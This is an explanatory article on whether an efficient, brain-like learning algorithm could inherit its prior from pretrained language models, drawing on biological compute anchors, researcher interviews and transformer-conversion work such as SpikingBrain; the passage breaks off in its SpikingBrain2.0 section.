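# Bootstrapping a new, efficient learning algorithm from existing pretrained models

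## Why an efficient learning algorithm might still need an expensive prior

Bootstrapping a new learning algorithm from existing pretrained models is a proposed shortcut to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A pretrained model is a large neural network already trained on a broad body of data, such as a large language model (LLM), which predicts and produces text. The human brain learns from far less data than an LLM, and some researchers expect that engineers will one day write an algorithm that needs as little data as the brain does. But natural selection gave the brain a head start by shaping it over hundreds of millions of years, and a new algorithm might need a comparable one. The proposal is to get that head start from today's models. Nobody has yet built such a system, so the case for it rests on argument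 and on experiments with related systems.

### Data and compute

A learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes in response to data or experience, as distinct from what the system has learned. LLMs learn by gradient descent, which measures the error in a prediction and then shifts each of the network's weights (its internal numbers) slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The code for this is short, but the weights it produces take up terabytes in the largest models.

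Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs to get there, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications). The brain is much more sample-efficient than current AI models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who encounters about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, which at the upper end is nearly a million times as many.

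Developers can often reduce the data a learning algorithm needs by using more compute, or the reverse. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, beats the human baseline on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play. It learns an internal model of the game, plans inside that model and re-analyses its old moves, all of which takes extra computation per move. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) collects several similar results and concludes that most known ways of closing the data gap require more compute. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. As a commenter under the essay observed, it needs infinite compute but little data, unless the thing to be learned is very complex.

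### What a prior is worth

A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task, before seeing the task's data, that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. It can include structure, starting weights, drives or knowledge. Probability theory gives a way to measure it. Suppose only one of many hypotheses is correct, and the learner's prior gives it a probability of 2^-k. An observation provides one bit of evidence for that hypothesis if it is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under its rivals, so each bit doubles the odds. The odds start at roughly 2^k to 1 against, become even after k bits, and reach about a thousand to one in favour after ten more. The learner therefore needs about k bits of evidence to identify the correct hypothesis.

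With k = 30, the correct hypothesis is one of roughly a billion candidates, and the learner needs about 30 bits to identify it. With k = 10, there are only 1,024 candidates, so the learner needs 10 bits because the better prior supplies the other 20 in advance. If observations are noisy and each yields a hundredth of a bit, the first learner needs about 3,000 observations and the second about 1,000.

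The saving in compute can be much larger. A learner that checks candidates one at a time faces about a billion of them in the first case and about a thousand in the second, so the same 20 bits that cut its data by two thirds cut its search by a factor of a million. Gradient descent does not check candidates one at a time, and the savings in a real network will scale differently, but the example shows why a little prior information can save a lot of computation. A bad prior has the opposite effect. A learner that initially gives the truth a probability of 2^-50 needs 50 bits to find it, and one that gives it zero probability never does.

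What counts as the prior depends on when we start measuring learning. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but has already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and dealing with other people. All of that experience is part of the prior for learning to drive. If we start measuring at birth instead, the prior is only what comes from the genome and development in the womb.

### The cost of the search

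One can describe evolution as an outer loop of search around an inner loop of learning. In the inner loop, an animal's brain adjusts its connections through experience, and what it learns dies with it unless others copy it. In the outer loop, genomes vary, each lifetime is one trial, and the genomes of animals that leave more offspring become more common. Over generations, this search accumulates starting conditions for lifetime learning: the brain's wiring plan, its learning rules, and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

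*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to quantify both loops. The report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts when developers would have enough compute to train "transformative" AI. It uses several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, for the size of the training run.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* puts this at 10^24 FLOP, based on about 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds. The rate is close to the median estimate in Joe Carlsmith's study of brain computation, published by Coefficient Giving. Using the anchor as a forecast means assuming that a machine needs about as much computation to learn as a child does, without counting any computation needed to produce what the child was born with. Cotra gave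 it a weight of only 5%. She also didn't expect engineers to match the brain at once, and her median requirement on this hypothesis, with 2020 algorithms, was about 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation used by the outer loop, evolution. Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds, the time from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, by about 10^25 FLOP per second across all the animals alive at any moment, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP. The French AI safety centre CeSIA explains that the second figure comes from some 10^21 ancestors alive at a time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. This anchor assumes that developers must repeat the whole search using as much computation as evolution did. Cotra treated it as an upper bound and gave it a weight of 10%.

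The two anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, and where the compute needed falls between them depends on how much of the search a developer has to repeat. Training GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. Hardware has therefore been sufficient for years if developers can get the brain's prior without searching for it, but no foreseeable computer is close to powerful enough if they have to search as natural selection did.

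Both numbers are uncertain. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that the calculation counts only what happens inside neurons, although rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, and that the resulting error could span many orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review that uses energy use instead of neuron counts, gives a slightly lower estimate, with an upper bound of 2 × 10^40. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer considers the report's main forecast, which centred on the 2050s, plausible, but credits Cotra with getting many of the underlying assumptions right.

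Another reason not to treat 10^41 FLOP as the computation required for the human prior is that nearly all of it went on finding food and avoiding predators, and very little tested improvements to learning. The resulting genome is also small. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or six billion bits (750 megabytes), and only part of that concerns the brain. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by six billion bits gives more than 10^31 FLOP per bit, which suggests a very wasteful search. A better-directed search might find an equivalent prior with far less computation, though nobody has shown how much less.

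### Two accounts of the brain's efficiency

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is the leading advocate for a compact algorithm that learns nearly from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects brain-like AGI, a general AI that uses learning principles similar to those of the human brain. He thinks the core of it is the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He takes this algorithm to be more or less uniform, starting from random settings and repeating the same basic unit about a hundred million times. The whole design has to fit in a small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution on the African savannah had selected for. Byrnes does grant the brain some prior. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he accepts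 that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuned detail in the network's layout and settings, but he thinks a small team of programmers could find it by trial and error.

Byrnes bases his compute estimate on the brain's activity. Between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second, so at one FLOP per crossing the brain performs at most 10^14 FLOP per second, about as many as an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of 2023. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is well below this, because a program that implements the brain's algorithm directly should run far faster than one that simulates neurons. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one such card would be enough to run an AGI at human level and speed. By 2025 he guessed that one gaming card would also be enough to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training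 compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. An RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for that at its rated 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so his remark that one card might take "many months" implies a faster card or a smaller total. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes stresses that these are guesses, and critics have disputed his hardware estimates. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader pointed out that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, while activity in the brain is sparse and scattered. Jacob Cannell argued that memory limits would push training to around a thousand cards. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with brute force. Both low and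 high estimates call for caution, because none of the methods in the Carlsmith study directly gives the minimum compute needed. The most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

On the rival account, the brain has a modest learning algorithm and a very good starting point. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the fullest case for this view, arguing that fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner already has. A network with random weights needs an enormous number of examples, but after pretraining the same architecture can often pick up a new notation from one. Comparing a teenager with a self-driving system therefore means comparing a learner with two decades of preparation to one with none. The essay treats the innate drives that steer childhood learning as the output of a long outer optimisation. Engineers might rediscover a few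 compact ones, such as curiosity, but would probably need extra compute to find the rest again. It concludes that the compute needed to train an AGI is unlikely to be within a factor of a thousand of what the best consumer graphics card provides. This argument only partly supports an inherited prior that takes a lot of compute to find, because much of the preparation in these examples happens during childhood rather than through evolution, and the essay also credits the brain's size and its capacity for planning.

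Patel points out that the genome is far too small to hold anything like the weights of a pretrained model. He infers that evolution found good settings and good objectives, and that the brain does the equivalent of weight training within a lifetime. The genome's size limits how much the prior can contain, but even a short prior can take a lot of compute to find. A blind search that tested one candidate per FLOP could use 10^41 FLOP to try every string of only about 136 bits. Natural selection was not blind, because it could keep partial successes and build on them, and engineers also have neuroscience to guide them. The two accounts disagree about whether guided trial and error can find the brain's useful settings in a few years.

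Size alone might also explain some of the gap, without a special prior. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model, and larger networks need less data. Patel estimated how much less using the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. It gives a model's prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making N infinite removes only the middle term. Starting from the mix of size and data that minimizes training compute, the fitted exponents (about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data) imply that an infinitely large model could reach the same error with eight or nine times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. That is far short of the gap to be explained, which is a factor of thousands to a million. However,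 the calculation holds only for networks trained in the usual way, and Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, proposes that the brain escapes the usual curve by running an extremely oversized network at a very high learning rate. If that were right, efficiency would come from a training recipe, and there would be little to borrow from pretrained models.

### The argument for a borrowed prior

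A borrowed prior is one that an engineer takes from an existing trained model instead of finding it by a new search. The engineer might copy the model's weights, train on its outputs, or use it to write training material. The argument that such borrowing would change how a breakthrough arrives, and who controls it, has four premises:

1. Efficient learning depends on a prior that was costly to find.
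2. Pretrained models contain that prior, or a usable substitute for it.
3. Engineers can move it into a different algorithm at a small fraction of its original cost.
4. Once moved, it does not cap or slow the new learner.

From these its proponent would draw two conclusions:

- (A) The cost of the search no longer delays or smooths a breakthrough.
- (B) Whoever holds the pretrained models and the compute holds the breakthrough.

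Let S be the cost of finding the prior, T the cost of transferring it, and L the cost of the new algorithm's own learning. A developer who searches for the prior from scratch pays S + L, and one who borrows it from existing models pays T + L. Under premise 3, T is far below S. Premise 2 makes the transfer worth attempting, and under premise 4, whatever else comes along with the weights or the text does not raise L or reduce the final skill. Conclusion B also requires that outsiders cannot easily obtain the models.

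Patel notes that even after pretraining, AI systems need huge numbers of worked examples to master each further skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. This bears on premise 2. Either the models lack the part of the prior that lets people learn quickly, or they have it and gradient descent uses it poorly. A better algorithm would have something valuable to inherit only in the second case.

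The argument matters only if premise 1 is true. If Byrnes is right, S is a few years of work by a small team, and borrowing a prior saves almost nothing even if the other three premises hold. He does forecast a sudden breakthrough, but he expects it because the algorithm is simple, and his forecast doesn't depend on a borrowed prior. Owners of large clusters would also have no special control over a method that trains on a gaming card. If S is instead anywhere near the upper part of Cotra's range, nobody could find the new algorithm without a substitute for the search, and pretrained models are the obvious place to look for one.

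## What evolution built into the brain, and how much of it pretrained models contain

Premise 2 holds that pretrained models contain the brain's prior or a usable substitute for it. This is easier to judge piece by piece, because natural selection shaped at least four different things that a child brings to learning:

- an architecture and a learning rule, meaning the way the brain arranges its cells and the way their connections change with experience
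- inborn circuits and starting connections, which already do something useful at birth or soon after
- drives and reward signals, which make some outcomes pleasant and others painful
- a developmental schedule, which sets when each region matures and how easily it changes at each age

Children also learn the language, skills and knowledge that earlier generations developed. This culture isn't in the genome, but it supplies nearly everything a language model trains on.

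### Pretraining as a crude form of evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, he reasoned, but developers can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it enough knowledge and ability for further training to work. In OpenAI's early Universe project, he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining. An agent that starts from nothing presses keys and clicks more or less at random, rarely earns a reward, and so has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build agents of this kind on top of language models, and they are far more competent. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies a useful prior to a network that learns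 by gradient descent, though a different learning algorithm might not be able to use it.

Patel objected that a genome as small as ours can pass on only a procedure for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining writes the knowledge itself into the weights. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the network both memorises facts and develops internal circuits for solving problems and for learning from examples in its input. He wants to keep those circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove most of the facts.

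Karpathy thinks memorised facts interfere with a model's ability to reason. A language model can recite a random string after one or two training passes, which no person could do. He suspects that people's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, while models rely on memorised material even when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He guessed that a core able to reason without most of those facts would need only about a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in leading models at the time. He expected developers to produce it by cleaning up the training data and training a small model on the outputs of a much better one. He accepted that the core would still need some basic knowledge, because a system that had to look everything up could not think for itself.

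### Architecture and learning rule

The learning rule is the part of the prior that a developer has least reason to borrow, because a new algorithm would have its own. Byrnes thinks it is also the most important part. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of a person who pilots an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improves rapidly within a few hours. As with farming and rockets, the same brain design handles a task that no ancestor faced.

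Karpathy sees the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, as a partial counterpart to the brain. It can learn patterns from text, sound or video, much as the cortex can adapt to unusual inputs. When experimenters rerouted signals from animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, the animals still learned. But Karpathy finds no clear counterpart for several other brain parts, including the hippocampus, which helps form new memories, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and instinct.

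Pretrained models also contain a second learning procedure, which nobody programmed. A model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Karpathy described an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on sequences of paired numbers, x and y, that lay on a line. Given a new x, the network predicted the matching y, so it had learned to fit a line to whatever examples it received. The researchers found computations resembling gradient descent inside the network. If that holds more generally, pretraining is an outer loop that has found an inner learning procedure, the closest thing in a pretrained model to the learning rule that evolution found.

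In-context learning is fast but temporary. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. While reading a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and much of what the working memory holds may be redundant, but they fit Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a chapter much better with the chapter in its prompt than from training alone. The working memory is lost when the conversation ends. Karpathy contrasts this with sleep, during which the brain seems to move some of the day's experience into lasting connections. A developer who borrowed the in-context procedure would have to add a way to make its results permanent.

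### Inborn circuits and starting connections

A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. Karpathy uses this example to argue that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing as the genome specifies. The circuits behind such behavior are the clearest case of a prior that took a great deal of search to produce, because selection could test and refine them over an enormous number of lives.

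Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, doubts that this kind of prior explains human intellect. He told Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that our ancestors needed sight, hearing and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could have prepared us for them very well. He believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. But people also learn language, mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, even though these are much more recent. Sutskever takes this as a sign that "people might have just better machine learning, period". He added that neurons might also do more computation than researchers assume.

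If he is right, the brain's advantage in intellectual work comes mainly from its learning rule, and premise 1 fails for the skills that matter most to an AI developer. Models trained on text are also strongest in language, mathematics and programming, where, by his argument, evolution seems to have helped the brain least, and weakest in movement, where it helped most. These models could still be useful to a new learner, since starting out with a knowledge of mathematics saves years of study. But that would reduce L, the resources needed for the new algorithm's own learning, and not S, the resources needed to search for the brain's prior.

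The argument from recency has weaknesses, however. A new skill can draw on old circuits. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading reuses parts of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects, and mathematics may similarly draw on an older sense of quantity and space. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, which partly explains why these subjects suit the brain. And language is old enough that linguists still dispute how much of it is innate. A strong general-purpose prior could therefore help with skills that no ancestor practised.

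### Drives and reward signals

Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain by volume. Byrnes thinks all of it learns from scratch. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome largely specifies its circuits. They produce signals such as pain, hunger and pleasure, which train the learning subsystem and direct what it pursues. On this view, an engineer who had discovered the cortex's algorithm would still need to supply a steering system.

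Sutskever told Patel he remembered reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions contribute to what is called a value function in reinforcement learning (training by reward). A value function predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that the last move was bad, without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever thinks evolution may have hardcoded part of the human value function, and that this part still works in a world so unlike the one in which it evolved partly because it is simple.

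The case closely resembles that of "Elliot", a patient with frontal cortex damage treated by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. It is strong evidence that good decisions depend on emotion, but weaker evidence that the useful part is innate, because the cortex also learns which feelings suit which situations.

During pretraining, a model's only objective is to predict the next token. Developers then add rewards for particular tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, but nothing in the finished model works like hunger or curiosity to evaluate its experience from day to day. The model does contain a great deal of information about human drives. It can predict what would embarrass someone or make them proud, and developers already use language models to write rewards for other learners. Sutskever thought pretraining might yield a value function if developers were good enough at extracting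 what it contains, but he wasn't sure. Byrnes doubts that imitating people can replace a reward system.

Pretrained models might help most with the drives that are hardest to specify. Sutskever finds it easy to see how a genome could connect a smell sensor to a reward, but mysterious how it makes people care about their reputation, which the brain can recognise only after a lot of learning. He considered whether the genome might mark a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions in the remaining half. Byrnes answers that the steering subsystem has its own crude detectors, such as for faces, and that the learning subsystem learns to predict when they will fire. This attaches the signals to concepts that the genome could never have described. A language model already represents concepts such as reputation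 and shame, so a developer could in principle tie a reward directly to them.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argues that imitating text doesn't provide a prior. He told Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that a prior is a first guess that experience can later confirm or refute. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but it has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and its weights don't change when its replies have unexpected results. He contrasts this with infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes to find out what happens, without anyone showing them which muscles to use.

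Patel replied that the next token provides this kind of check, since the network predicts it during training and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Sutton's view was that the next token is what the model should say, so predicting it teaches the model nothing about how the world will react. Patel also pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to discovering how the physical world behaves.

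Sutton is right that a pretrained model has no goal of its own in his sense. But a developer can add one and then measure whether the imitation-trained weights speed up the learning that follows. Karpathy's web agents suggest that they do, and a web page is an environment that responds to the agent's actions. If a prior is whatever makes some conclusions easier to reach, those weights contain one. Sutton's doubts are stronger for physical skills, where text describes results but not the movements that produced them.

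He also doesn't object to copying itself. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital agent could start from a copy of what another agent had learned, and he expects this to save far more than learning from people would. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he added that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that he objects to systems that stop learning once people start using them. So he accepts a borrowed prior, but would want it to come from an agent that had learned from its own experience.

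### The developmental schedule

Brain regions mature at different times, and some change easily only at certain ages. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens with one eye kept closed for their first few months never gained normal sight in it, while the same treatment had little effect on adult cats. Young children keep few memories of particular events but pick up languages very quickly. Patel suggested that the poor memory and the fast language learning might be connected, and Karpathy, who regards poor memory as an advantage, found the idea interesting.

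Language models are also trained on a schedule, but a much simpler one. Developers usually reduce the size of the weight changes as training goes on, save some of their best data for late in the run, and then move to reinforcement learning. They shuffle most of the documents, so a network may train on a physics paper before a nursery rhyme. The larger difficulty for anyone reusing a pretrained model is that its weights come from the end of the schedule, so copying them is more like starting with an adult's brain than with a newborn's.

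This could matter a great deal if the new algorithm has to keep learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a standard network starts with random weights and that training gradually uses up the variety they provide. Continual backprop, a method he helped develop, restores some of that variety by regularly adding new units with random weights. He also wants every weight to have its own learning speed, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and leaves most of the network's knowledge intact. His former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, doubts that anyone could just start updating an existing model with these algorithms. He would train a new model with them from the beginning, because they learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. If he is right, copied weights would lack an important part of the prior. However, Oak Lab has a commercial interest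 in that conclusion, and the two founders said they hope to build the combined method over the next couple of years.

Adult brains are still quite flexible. Javed mentioned people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, but who can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

### Culture

Pretrained models have absorbed more written culture than any person could. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. He says each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Sutton agreed with this account, but considered culture a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

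Others give it a much larger role. In the Karpathy interview, Patel cited the AI researcher Quintin Pope's argument that humans seem to have had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. Pope suggests that they needed the time between to build a way of accumulating knowledge across generations. Language models get the results of that process from their training text. Karpathy agreed only in part, because models at that time did not write books for other models or build up their own body of knowledge.

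Culture is thus the part that pretrained models can most clearly supply, but it supports premise 2 the least. Children learn it during their lifetimes, so it isn't part of the prior that evolution took so long to find. A new algorithm as efficient as the brain could also learn it from the original books. Getting it from a pretrained model instead would save reading time, which again reduces L and leaves S unchanged.

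### Correct outputs from a badly organised network

Even if a model has the right abilities, its weights may organise them in a way that makes them hard to build on. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) explores this possibility in small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

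Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations from them. A skull emerged over many generations as people followed whatever looked interesting, though nobody had set out to make one. For comparison, the researchers used gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture to reproduce the same pictures, and the resulting images were nearly identical.

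The two networks were very different inside. Each internal unit also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw its values as an image. In the Picbreeder network, the units formed orderly, often symmetrical patterns, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye while the rest remained a recognisable face. In the network trained by gradient descent, the patterns were jumbled, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull.

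The researchers call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, for example by encoding the left and right sides of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled because the same weights affect unrelated features. Neither fault shows up in the finished picture, but both interfere with further learning. To draw a wider skull, a network that stores the two sides separately has to learn the change twice, and each adjustment may damage something else. If it stored symmetry once, a single change could move both sides together.

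In conversation with Patel, Sutskever drew a similar contrast between two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Contest results alone would not reveal the difference between them, but Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career and thinks current models resemble the first.

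The networks in this experiment differ greatly from large language models. Each had only one picture to reproduce, so training did little to favour reusable structure. Training on trillions of varied tokens does more to favour structure that is shared between tasks. Picbreeder's images had also been selected through many human choices, so the networks behind them are an unusually favourable example of evolved networks. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the finding extends to large models. If it does, copying a model's weights would copy its poor organisation along with its abilities. A learner trained only on the model's outputs would form its own internal organisation, which could be better or worse.

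### Comparing the genome with a model's weights

Comparing sizes suggests that a large model has plenty of room for everything evolution discovered, but it does not settle premise 2. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes. (The three gigabytes that Patel mentioned is roughly what it takes to store each letter as a full byte.) A model with a trillion weights, at the common precision of 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, about 2,700 times as much.

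A model's file size doesn't show how useful its priors are, because it measures everything the model stores. The value of a prior depends on how much it raises the odds of the correct hypothesis in a new task. A memorised telephone directory takes up a lot of space and doesn't help with learning to drive, while the assumption that objects continue to exist when out of sight takes up very little and helps with almost every task that involves seeing. Some facts do speed up later learning, as Spanish vocabulary does for someone studying Italian, but the number of facts a system stores is a poor guide to how quickly it will learn something unrelated to them.

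A model's weights are the product of training, so they correspond more naturally to an adult's synapses than to the genome. The genome corresponds to the short program that specifies the architecture and runs the training. Karpathy's cognitive core would be closer to the genome in size, since a billion weights take up two gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 500 megabytes at four bits, which is less than the genome. But files of similar size can have entirely different contents, so a better test of premise 2 is to give the same learner an unfamiliar task twice, once starting from a pretrained model and once from random weights, and measure how much less data and computation it needs with the pretrained start.

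## Initialization: starting a new architecture from old weights

The most direct way to borrow a prior is to initialize a new model with weights copied or converted from an old one instead of random numbers. Premise 3 is that moving a prior into a different algorithm takes a small fraction of the resources needed to find it. Nobody has tried this with a brain-like algorithm, but many teams have converted trained transformers into other architectures, usually to reduce the compute needed to process long texts. These conversions test whether a prior survives a change of architecture, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would survive a change of learning algorithm, because the converted models still learn by gradient descent.

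### Attention and its replacements

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into proportions with the softmax function, and outputs the average of the values in those proportions. Reading a text twice as long therefore takes about four times as many comparisons, and the model has to keep every earlier key and value in memory.

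Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The output for token t is then the sum of (q_t · k_s) v_s over the tokens s so far. The query q_t is the same in every term, so the layer can take it outside the sum and store only a running total:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

Multiplying S_t by the current query gives the output. The layer is recurrent, meaning it updates a fixed-size memory one token at a time. If each key and value has 128 numbers, S_t has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens. A long book has to fit into the same space, so details get lost. Another replacement, sliding-window attention, keeps the softmax but attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

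All of these layers start from queries, keys and values. The trained weights that compute them can therefore go straight into the new layer.

### Converting a trained model

Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, give one of the clearest recipes. They worked with Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download from the Chinese company Alibaba, and turned them into hybrids of ordinary attention and recurrent layers:

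1. Copy the parts that fit. The feed-forward blocks stay as they are, and each attention layer's weights go into a new recurrent layer. Components with no counterpart in the old model start from random or standard settings.
2. Align each new layer with the old one. The new layer receives the same input as the attention layer it may replace, and gradient descent adjusts it until the two outputs are close. The rest of the network doesn't change.
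3. Match the whole model to the original. The hybrid trains on a billion tokens to give the same next-token probabilities as the original.
4. Continue training. The hybrid trains on another billion tokens of longer text, with smaller weight changes.

Before the third step, the team decides which attention layers to keep. It replaces one layer at a time with a new one and measures how much worse the model gets at recalling details from a text and at answering common-sense questions. It keeps ordinary attention in the quarter of the layers that matter most for recall relative to common sense.

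The whole procedure takes 2.3 billion tokens, compared with about 7 billion to 400 billion for the earlier methods that Chen and colleagues list. When they converted their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights, its score on a set of common-sense tests fell from 58.5% to 55.9%.

### SpikingBrain

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, set out in *SpikingBrain* to build language models with features of the brain. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, and produced two models.

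The smaller one, SpikingBrain-7B, keeps all the feed-forward, query, key and value weights. Half of its attention layers now use linear attention, and the other half use sliding windows of about 4,000 tokens. The team added as few new weights as possible, because a short run with small weight changes cannot properly train many randomly initialized ones. It skipped the separate alignment and matching steps and trained the whole network to predict text. Training used 100 billion tokens in passages of 8,000 tokens, then 20 to 30 billion each at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000.

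SpikingBrain-76B also enlarges the network, replacing the feed-forward block in 21 of its 28 layers with 17 copies of that block. One copy processes every token, and a small router also sends each token to one of the other 16. The copies start identical and gradually specialise. About 12 billion of the 76 billion weights are active for any token. This model keeps full attention in four layers, and its conversion took about 160 billion tokens.

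The team used several hundred C550 chips from the Chinese manufacturer MetaX and reports more than two weeks of training without interruption. In a speed test, each chip processed 1,558 tokens per second for the 7B model. At that rate, 150 billion tokens take about 27,000 chip-hours, or four to five days on 256 chips, though the longer passages would run more slowly.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8%, against 74.2% for the model it came from. It scored 69.8% against 81.6% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, and 70.9% against 72.8% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Pan and colleagues describe this as recovering nearly 90% of the original's performance. But MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and the new model kept about 83% of the original's lead over guessing. The 76B model came within two points of the original on MMLU, although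 it also uses more weights per token.

These scores come from versions without spikes. Neurons in the brain communicate by brief electrical pulses. The team imitates this by rounding each signal inside the network to a whole number of spikes, using a threshold that adjusts to the average signal. For the 7B model, this step took about an hour and a half on one chip. Combined with coarser weights, it lowered the average score on seven tests by 1.2 points. On ordinary hardware, the spikes are only small whole numbers. Pan and colleagues estimate that chips designed for spikes would use 97.7% less energy for the multiplications than standard 16-bit arithmetic, but this assumes idealised hardware.

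SpikingBrain therefore resembles the brain in how it sends signals and stores recent information, but it has nothing like the learning algorithm of the cortex, to which Byrnes attributes the brain's advantage. Like the model it came from, SpikingBrain is trained by gradient descent to predict text.

### SpikingBrain2.0

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) cut the token count by a factor of ten in *SpikingBrain2.0*. They converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 36-layer model already trained to follow instructions, into a model with about 5 billion weights. In 26 layers, they replaced ordinary attention with linear attention that has an enlarged memory. Nine others use sparse attention, which computes exact attention over only the most relevant blocks of earlier text, and the last layer keeps full attention. The team chose the nine by replacing each layer in turn and seeing where performance dropped sharply.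 Most were near the start of the network, where an error affects every later layer.

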